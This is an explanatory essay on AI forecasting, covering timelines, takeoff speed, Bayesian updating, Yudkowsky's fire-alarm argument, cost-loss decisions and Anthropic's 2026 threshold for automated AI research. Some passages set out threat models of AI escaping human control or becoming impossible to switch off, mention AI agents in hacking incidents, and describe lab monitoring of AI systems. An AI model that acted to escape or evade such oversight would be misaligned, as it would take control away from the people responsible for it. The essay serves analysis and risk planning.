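# When to Update AI Forecasts: Evidence, Timelines and Takeoff

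## Timelines, takeoff and what it means to update

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, and how fast it will improve after that. People were doing this well before the current boom. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would match human intelligence in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. For a long time few people outside the field cared much about such dates, but officials, investors and AI companies now plan around them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, finds that over five years expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) shifted from mid-century towards the near term. Anyone who relies on a forecast therefore has to decide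 when new evidence should change it, and by how much.

### Timelines as distributions

To forecasters, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. In conversation, people usually reduce it to a single year, most often the median, the date by which the forecaster sees an even chance. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a fuller forecast in the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Lifland put a 10% chance on coding being fully automated by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. Quoting only "2032" leaves out the 10% chance that full automation was at most about eighteen months away and the 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

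Two people can share a median forecast and still disagree about next year. Suppose that at the end of 2026 both give even odds of some milestone by the end of 2033. One thinks that current methods either very nearly suffice or lack something basic, and so puts 15% on 2027 and leaves a long tail running past 2060. The other thinks progress is steady, and so puts 1% on 2027 and almost all the rest between 2030 and 2037. The first person thinks the milestone is fifteen times as likely to arrive next year, which matters to a government deciding whether it needs an emergency plan. For the same reason, becoming less sure can raise the chance of an early date. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that giving weight to other people's views widens the commenter's distribution and makes its median later, but also raises the probability of very short timelines.

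When a distribution has a long right tail, the mode, or most likely single year, falls before the median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland says that nearly everyone on the team thought the year in the scenario's title was at or close to the mode, while the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a somewhat later median by the time of publication. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with the group's new medians, as the group complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, so some of the delay they reported came from switching statistics.

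Timelines also depend on conditions, which readers tend to miss and forecasters sometimes leave unclear. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project admitted it had not been clear about whether it was predicting what will actually happen or what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. It chose the latter. A 2028 median of this kind could be sound even if governments halt development in 2027 and the predicted AI doesn't arrive until 2035.

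### Milestones and takeoff

None of this helps until the forecaster has said which event the date refers to. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists some of the events people have in mind when they talk about timelines: the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, AI being visibly in charge, everyone being dead, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be months or decades apart.

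A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how much the choice of milestone matters. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap may be real, since automating labour requires firms to adopt the machines after they are invented. But Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about a single milestone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

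"AGI by year X" has a worse problem, because the speaker and the listener may not share any definition of AGI. In September 2026, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind called it premature to say that AGI had been achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently claimed that it had. The forecast "AGI by 2026" was therefore either already true or still open, depending on whom one asked. Definitions differ even within Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis means a system with every cognitive capability humans have, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics on the level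 of Einstein's. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes Hassabis adding physical skill to the list.

The AI Futures Project avoids the word by defining its earlier milestones by what a company would choose. An Automated Coder (AC) exists when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Unlike a SAR, an AC may lack research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a broader milestone, which the group defines as AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

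These definitions are much better than "AGI", but people will still argue over whether a milestone has passed, because no company will ever face the choice. AC and SAR also concern only the work of building AI, so a forecaster can expect a SAR soon and still think that everyone else's job will change slowly. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes roughly this separation in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no milestone reached in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

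Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Forecasters usually mark the end of takeoff at superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A takeoff forecast is a separate probability distribution from a forecast of when takeoff starts, so a forecaster can expect a late start and still expect a fast takeoff. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for automated coding was 2032, and he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within one year of it and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

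### Bayes's rule in odds form

An update is a change in a probability made because of new evidence. Bayes's rule gives its size, and the rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one chance in favour for every four against. The evidence enters as a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Then

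posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a SAR arrives before the end of 2028. An outside evaluator then reports that progress at a leading lab has sped up. The forecaster thinks this report had a 60% chance of appearing if a SAR will arrive by then and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and multiplying the prior odds of 1:4 by 3 gives 3:4. That is a probability of about 43%, so the hypothesis is still more likely false than true.

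A dramatic report that would have appeared either way has a likelihood ratio near 1 and shouldn't change anyone's forecast. Zvi makes a version of this point against forecasters who revised sharply in November 2026, after METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the pace of research at the AI company Anthropic. He asks what people had expected the report to say, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their own speed in public.

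The absence of evidence also has a likelihood ratio. In the example, the chance that the report fails to appear is 40% if a SAR is close and 80% if it is not. The ratio is one half, so if no report appears, the odds fall to 1 to 8 and the probability drops to 11%. Beforehand, the forecaster has a 28% chance of ending at 43% and a 72% chance of ending at 11%, which average out to the original 20%. The average must match the current forecast, because a forecaster who expects, on balance, to move up next month ought to have moved up already.

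Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) applies the same reasoning to real evidence. Its author had thought atypically fast progress in 2025 quite plausible, did not see it, and lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028. The author also considered a reason to raise the probability of full automation by 2033, which was that another year of data could justify more trust in extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The author judged the downward considerations stronger, but the example shows that the same evidence can give reasons to lower the probability of automation by an early date and raise it for a later one. The general procedure is to treat each possible arrival date as a hypothesis, multiply its probability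 by how probable the observation would be if that date were correct, and rescale the results so that they total 100%.

The arithmetic is trivial. The likelihood ratio is the hard part, and for AI it nearly always rests on somebody's judgement.

### Who makes the forecasts

Forecasts from expert surveys are updated only when someone repeats the survey. Between the 2022 and 2023 Grace surveys, the median forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Some of that change may reflect who replied. Survey results are also slow to reach print. The journal version of the 2023 results came out in October 2025.

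Organisers of forecasting tournaments ask a group of forecasters questions with deadlines and score the answers afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025, is a related project that tracks expert opinion over time. Scoring holds forecasters accountable, but tournaments cannot yet score forecasts about AGI itself, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

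Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold respond fastest to new evidence because users can revise their forecasts at any time and written criteria settle each question. In late 2025, an aggregate of the two gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

Quantitative modellers forecast with an explicit model of AI progress, and they update the forecast by adding new data or changing the model. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which ties the arrival of AGI to the computing power needed to train it, originally gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Changing the model can matter just as much. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed its median date for automated coding back by several years, mostly because it had rethought how AI speeds up research. The group's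 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets out a tentative plan to revise its forecasts every quarter.

Lab leaders see evidence that nobody else does, and they revise their forecasts in interviews. In January 2026, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away. By about the start of June, his forecast was "2030 plus or minus a year". In October, it was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Progress in autonomous agents seems to explain part of the change. But Hassabis has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change reflects evidence rather than advocacy.

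Sarma and colleagues think the signal is stronger because most of these methods have moved towards earlier dates. That is true only to the extent that the forecasters reached their views separately, but they read one another. The commenter on *Broad Timelines* usually states probabilities close to those they held before deferring to anyone else, to avoid a cascade in which everybody defers to everybody.

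### The range of views in late 2026

At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. According to CNA, Legg was still comfortable in September with a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the ordinary cognitive work of most people. Hassabis's October estimate of two to three years is for a much more demanding standard, the full range of human cognition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Gary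 Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, wrote in mid-2026 that AGI in Hassabis's sense will not come this decade.

Some of this spread disappears when people answer the same question. In their November debate, Erdil and Kokotajlo both estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20%, despite the 2040 median, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Those are odds of 1 to 4 and better than 1 to 1, so strong but conceivable evidence, with a likelihood ratio of a little over 4, would move Erdil to Kokotajlo's position.

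Forecasters who wait for the strongest evidence may get it only after the decisions that depend on it have been made. Benchmark scores appear soon after each new model, but they are weak evidence because developers can tune for them, test questions leak into training data, and scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Investigations inside a lab provide stronger evidence but take longer. METR's report on Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest single influence on their revision, came out on November 5, 2026, after an eleven-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The speed-up was about a year old when the public got its best measurement of it. The most convincing evidence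 would be a SAR at work, but by then takeoff may already have begun.

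## Working out by when the evidence is needed

Late evidence does harm only when a decision can't wait for it. A firm choosing an AI subscription can correct a mistaken forecast next month, but a government that needs a year and a half to build a safeguard may start too late for the safeguard to matter. So forecasters need to know who will use a forecast, and how long those people take to act, before asking what would change it.

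### The fire-alarm argument

The best-known argument that people will wait too long comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2017 he responded to people who proposed putting off work on AI safety until AGI was visibly closer. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. The students were checking each other's faces to see whether this was an emergency, while trying to look calm themselves.

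Yudkowsky concluded from this that fire alarms work by creating common knowledge. Smoke coming under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, but people are more willing to leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving.

He argued that AI will never have such a bell. Experts have often thought a technology was distant when it had nearly arrived. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If leading researchers can't see what is coming, people who don't know the newest methods have little chance. Researchers also tend to judge how far off a technology is by how hard the work feels with current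 tools, and work at the frontier always feels hard.

Impressive results don't settle the matter either, because people can always decide that the task was easier than it looked. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that a machine could win at chess without much general ability. Yudkowsky also described a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them named putting away the dishes and scoring 80–90% on a test of pronoun understanding. A few months later, researchers made a surprising advance on the pronoun test, though scores stayed below 80%. He took the silence to mean that people who were confident about the next few decades had no working model even of the next two years.

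He concluded that no sign short of AGI itself will convince everybody, and that anyone waiting for one is just delaying.

### The social claim and the evidential claim

Yudkowsky was making both a social claim, that no event will make it generally acceptable to act, and an evidential claim, that no event will enable even a careful observer to tell that AGI is close. Someone can accept the social claim and reject the evidential one, for which the case is much weaker.

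A sign that sensible people disagree about is still evidence, and might have a likelihood ratio of 2. Three independent signs of that strength would multiply the odds by eight, raising a probability of 10% to about 47%. Yudkowsky's own account of the smoke supports this, since he says that the smoke is better evidence than the alarm and that the students lacked only permission to react. A lone forecaster doesn't need permission, but a minister or chief executive often does, because they have to persuade other people.

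His history is also one-sided. He chose people who said "fifty years" and were then surprised, but Moravec's prediction of human-level machines by 2010 was too early, and a fair test would count both kinds of error. Besides, a surprised forecaster has not necessarily made a mistake. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet, is always 5%, so a perfect forecaster would say "about twenty more" before every roll, including the last. AI development is different because much that can be measured builds up beforehand, including the length of the tasks that models can complete.

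Katja Grace, who runs the expert surveys mentioned earlier, replied to the social claim in *Beyond Fire Alarms* in 2021. Grace doubted that fear of embarrassment explains as much inaction as Yudkowsky thought. Real fire alarms also don't work much like the one in his argument, since people often ignore them and often leave burning buildings without hearing one. Grace thinks permission to act comes in degrees. A warning from a respected scientist, a survey, or a colleague who acts first each makes action slightly easier, and a group that is stuck can look for more such nudges instead of waiting for an alarm.

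### How the argument has held up

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. That is a gold-medal score, which researchers had set as a public challenge for AI in 2019. The result did not cause general alarm. The Redwood Research author discussed earlier became more doubtful about early dates within weeks, and the AI Futures Project had pushed back its forecast by the end of the year.

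These forecasters had reasons, since Olympiad problems are short and have known solutions. A high score might show only that AI was good at Olympiad problems, much as the 1997 match showed only that it was good at chess. In hindsight the medal looks more informative than that. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI has since helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But Yudkowsky was right about this episode. Hindsight makes every sign look clearer, and in 2025 nobody could be sure which of that year's results would matter.

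His predictions matched the public reaction of 2026 less well. He had expected that even when AGI was nearly built, the heads of major research groups would still be writing articles about why it was foolish to worry. Instead, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for companies to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Prominent researchers signed an open letter warning about recursive self-improvement. AI agents had also been involved in several widely reported hacking incidents.

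This looks more like Grace's picture than Yudkowsky's. Several partial alarms together, rather than any single one, made it respectable to say that AI was moving dangerously fast. But people still disagreed, as Yudkowsky had predicted they would until the end. A president and the head of the largest chip company looked at the same events and drew the opposite conclusion. The signs also came late, since METR's assessment of Anthropic dates the speed-up to October 2025, nearly a year before Amodei's essay.

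So the strong social claim, that people will not feel able to speak or act before AGI arrives, was wrong, but the weaker claim that no event will convince everyone has not been refuted. Whether people reacted soon enough depends on when the deadline is.

### The point of no return and economic growth

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the point of no return is a better deadline than the day AGI arrives, and that it need not be a visible event. Before machines control anything, they might already be running in too many places to switch off, or the institutions that could have stopped them might no longer be able to agree on anything. Evidence that arrives after the point of no return is useless to someone hoping to influence the outcome.

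Kokotajlo used this to criticise economic growth as a signal. Many economists and some AI researchers have said they will believe in transformative AI when they see it in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. GDP is an attractive measure because governments already collect it, no AI company can tune a model to raise it, and it reflects useful work rather than test scores.

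Evidence from GDP could arrive too late, because AI raises GDP only after many firms have bought it, reorganised around it and sold more as a result. The abilities that could settle the outcome, such as AI research, hacking, persuasion and military planning, need very few users. A single laboratory could develop and use them all while most of the economy carried on as before. If a laboratory doubled the speed of its 3,000 researchers, the gain would be too small to notice in GDP statistics. Even at $1 million per researcher each year, the extra work would be worth $3 billion, about a hundredth of one per cent of US output.

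The argument shows only that the point of no return may come before growth speeds up. If AI systems needed new factories and millions of robots before they could escape human control, the building work would appear in the statistics first. Still, people who propose waiting for growth to speed up have to explain why the dangerous uses of AI would come after the profitable ones, and they rarely do.

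### The case that there will be time to respond

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do give such an explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting them, and argue that the later stages determine how quickly AI affects society. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners took about forty years to get large productivity gains from it, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Adoption is slower still in hospitals, courts and power stations, where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, and societies to see accidents while they are small and adjust.

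Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a very capable system automatically gains power over anyone. People have to connect it to something first, and they can refuse or do so under supervision. They therefore favour resilience (better defences and quicker recovery, whatever AI turns out to do) over drastic measures based on a forecast. For example, if a government restricts AI to a few licensed companies and the forecast turns out to be wrong, it may find the resulting concentration of power hard to reverse.

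This argument is strong for the economy as a whole, where adoption normally lags invention by years. It is much weaker for the companies that build AI, because they are their own first customers. They can use a new model to help build the next one without persuading a hospital board or waiting for a regulator. In November 2026 Anthropic imposed a delay on itself, promising not to use a new frontier model this way for the first 14 days after training it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei describing this as a small first step towards a speed limit.

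The two sides disagree about whether AI can do irreversible harm while only a laboratory is using it. If it can't, the deadline may be decades away and GDP is a good indicator, but if it can, the deadline could come within a few years of AI research speeding up. Forecasters who are unsure should give both possibilities some weight, and how they divide that weight matters more than their median forecast.

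### Counting back from the deadline

Suppose that the point of no return is 30 months away, that a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and that the indicator its builders are watching reports 6 months late. They must start work by month 12. The newest reading they will have in month 12 describes the world in month 6. So

time left for learning = 30 − 18 − 6 = 6 months.

Nothing AI does after month 6 can affect the decision. If the builders also need three months to get the money approved, they have three months to learn rather than six.

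Published measurements often lag by more than this. The public learned about the speed-up at Anthropic roughly a year after it began. With a lag of 12 months, the sum comes to zero. Only events that have already happened can then inform the decision, so the builders may as well decide now.

The date of the point of no return is uncertain, so it should be treated as a probability distribution, but the sum uses a single known date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that it comes within 18 months, 30% within 24 months and 50% within 30. The 30 months in the sum is then only the median. Builders who need the full 18 months have a 10% chance of finishing too late if they start today, 30% if they start in month 6, and 50% if they start in month 12. Each six months of waiting adds 20 percentage points to the chance of finishing too late.

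The same reasoning applies to someone who mostly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. Such a person might give that view an 80% chance of being right, which would put the point of no return decades away, and give the other 20% to a point of no return in 30 months. The median is decades off, but starting after month 12 still carries a 20% risk of being late, so the early possibility sets the deadline even for someone who thinks it unlikely.

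### How probable is probable enough?

A 20% risk may or may not justify action, depending on what action costs. Meteorologists have a rule for such decisions, the cost-loss rule. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and that, if the bad event happens, it avoids a loss of *L*. Someone who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. Someone who does nothing loses *L* with probability *p*, which is *pL* on average. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

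*p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose a ministry could prepare an emergency plan for £20 million that would avoid £500 million of damage if a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives before the end of 2028. The threshold for acting is 20/500, or 4%. In the earlier example of Bayes's rule, the forecaster moved from 20% to 43% after reading an outside report. That update doesn't change the decision on this plan, because the ministry should already have acted at 20%. It does change the decision on a larger programme that costs £150 million and would avoid the same damage, because the threshold is then 30%. If the larger programme would work only half the time, it would avoid £250 million on average, so the threshold would rise to 60% and a forecast of 43% would be too low to justify it.

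Forecasters need precision only near a threshold at which somebody will act. If every available precaution has a threshold of 5% or 70%, a long argument over whether the probability is 25% or 35% is a waste of time.

The rule also implies a great many false alarms. A ministry that acts every time the probability reaches 4% will be wrong 24 times out of 25. On paper it doesn't mind, since 25 plans at £20 million cost no more than the one loss they avoid. In practice, people stop listening. If each false alarm also costs £30 million in lost credibility, the ministry should act only when

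*p* > (20 + 30)/(500 + 30),

or about 9%. False alarms about AI can do more direct harm as well. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, while slow ones could leave people exposed to serious risks. Cheap measures that a government can revise lower the cost of being wrong in either direction.

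Irreversible precautions need more care, because evidence that arrives later may show they are unnecessary. Suppose the ministry can't recover the £20 million once it has spent it, and the probability of a SAR by the end of 2028 is 20%. Evidence arriving in six months will settle whether one is coming by that date. Under the rule, the ministry should act now. But if the plan will still work in six months, the ministry can wait and pay only if the evidence shows that a SAR is coming, which costs £4 million on average instead of £20 million.

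By then, however, the plan may no longer work. If *q* is the chance of this, given that a SAR is on its way, the average cost of waiting is £4 million plus *q* times £96 million. This reaches £20 million, the cost of acting now, when *q* is about 17%, so the ministry should wait only if *q* is lower than that. If the loss were £5 billion rather than £500 million, the threshold would fall to under 2%. Real evidence is rarely so conclusive, which makes waiting even less attractive.

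A law or a halt to development is hard to reverse, as people who urge delay often point out, and the calculation above accounts for this. But passing the point of no return is also irreversible, and if the loss is large enough, even a small chance of missing the deadline outweighs the benefits of waiting.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If so, society could choose some advance in AI more or less arbitrarily, agree beforehand that it will count as the alarm, and practise responding to it. AI companies have tried something similar with if-then commitments, in which they promise to put specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability. Karnofsky compares these commitments to the first rough version of a software product. Companies write them quickly, with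 thin justification, and expect to improve them, because mature methods of risk management could take decades to develop.

Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023. In March 2025, Anthropic split its thresholds for automated AI research into two levels, one of them a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which AI improves. In the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company can reach the threshold for automated research in either of two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is dramatic acceleration, which has two conditions:

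- Anthropic observes *or expects* double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares the rate both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, rather than from more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

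Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

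The words "or expects" matter most here because they allow a company to act on a forecast. If it had to observe the doubling first, it would need to train several models, test them and fit a trend, and by then the research behind those models would be long finished.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

During 2026, people with access to much the same information disagreed. In February Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that conclusion inadequately supported. In August Anthropic said that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reported that it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed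 it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

In November Ajeya Cotra read METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy and judged that the company had already crossed the line. Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as the work of colleagues. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

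Anthropic's answer came sooner, in the paperwork for its stock-market listing. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, in the technical document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was unsure. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

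So the threshold worked like a fire alarm in one respect, since it led Anthropic to say publicly that the threshold had been passed. But the company said so quietly. Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages, and it did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. Its redactions to METR's report also cover forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the expectation behind the decision. The admission is also slightly weaker evidence because it appears in a prospectus, where companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk.

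### What crossing the threshold changes

A warning is useful only if people act on it. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026, partly because an executive saw no sense in one company binding itself while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that its thresholds had failed to give the industry a clear signal for joint action. AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* says the company described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models came close to a threshold and nobody could tell whether they had crossed it.

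Anthropic says it will fund ambitious security research at this threshold, keep central records of all critical development work, and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will also test its models' goals more systematically and publish the results. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop even its own chief executive from misusing the models, but says it cannot commit to those measures on its own.

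On November 30 Amodei announced the 14-day waiting period and said Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues and would last longer if progress on safety fell short. Neither the waiting period nor the delay was on the list attached to the threshold, so the company's response was partly improvised.

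Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop altogether, called the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would come to at most 12 weeks in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would come to between 12 and 18 months. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build, Amodei's period could be long enough for most or all of the work, while 12 weeks would barely cover the planning.

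Anthropic's experience counts more against sharp thresholds than against deciding in advance. Much of the argument in the autumn was over whether a number was slightly below or above 2. METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up in benchmark scores ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data could not settle the question, and nearly every precaution worth taking at 2.0 is also worth taking at 1.9. Under the cost-loss rule, a company would instead estimate the probability that progress has doubled and set a different probability for triggering each precaution. It could start keeping central records at 10%, because they cost little and it can stop at any time, but halt training only at a much higher probability. Anthropic's policy already acknowledges that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, but the company had not yet done so when it announced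 that it had met the main threshold.

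## Deciding in advance what the evidence should do to the forecast

A ministry or company that ties its precautions to a probability needs to know that the probability changes for good reasons. But forecasters may be tempted to decide what a piece of news means only after reading it. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described where this led in their trials. A wicked life was taken as proof of guilt, but so was a good one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison also counted as proof. Yudkowsky retells this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and points out that someone who follows a single trial hears only one branch of the argument, which is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

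AI forecasters can make the same mistake as Spee's judges without noticing. If they take an impressive new model to mean that AGI is close, and a disappointing one to mean that the labs are hiding their best work, then no release can count against an early date.

### Today's forecast as an average of later ones

The first example of Bayes's rule ended with a check: the forecasts that someone might hold after seeing the evidence had to average out to the one they held already. This holds in general. Call the hypothesis H and the possible observation E. The forecaster will either see E or not, so

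P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E),

where P(H | E) is the probability they would give H after seeing E. Yudkowsky's name for this is conservation of expected evidence. If seeing E would raise the forecast, failing to see it has to lower the forecast. A likely small rise also has to balance an unlikely large fall.

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to worries about AI. He had noticed that many people became much more worried each time a better model came out, including people who had expected better models. His main example was GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model from OpenAI. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to them. If it is, they will put the chance of doom, meaning an existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, at 50%. If it isn't, they will put it at 10%. Their forecast today should therefore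 be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Carlsmith worried that people don't do this calculation, or do it with the wrong inputs. While GPT-6 is still an abstraction, the same person might put the probability of doom at 20% if it is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, which comes to 18% overall. Then GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, and they say 50%. Its arrival can't justify going from 20% to 50%, because the 20% already assumed a scary-smart model.

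This person would also lose money. Suppose that today somebody offers them a deal which takes effect only if GPT-6 is scary smart. The buyer will pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 in the event of doom. The seller thinks the ticket will be worth $20 in that case and gladly agrees. When the model appears, the seller values the ticket at $50 and has to part with it for $30. They have lost $20 by their own reckoning, although everything went as they had expected. (Nobody could collect on a bet about doom, but a bet about an arrival date would go wrong in the same way.)

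Carlsmith had made a version of this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put 5% on doom by 2070, and 65% on someone building the relevant kind of AI by then. Dividing the first number by the second gives about an 8% chance of doom if such systems exist. On reflection, he expected to be much more worried than that when faced with a machine that beats humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

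The same check works for timelines. Zvi criticized the sharp revisions of November 2026 because he thought people should have known roughly what METR would find at Anthropic. Suppose someone had thought it 80% likely that METR would report a large speed-up, and moved to 50% on a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 when it did. They should have been at 40% or more before the report came out. Only someone who found the report surprising had good reason to make a big jump.

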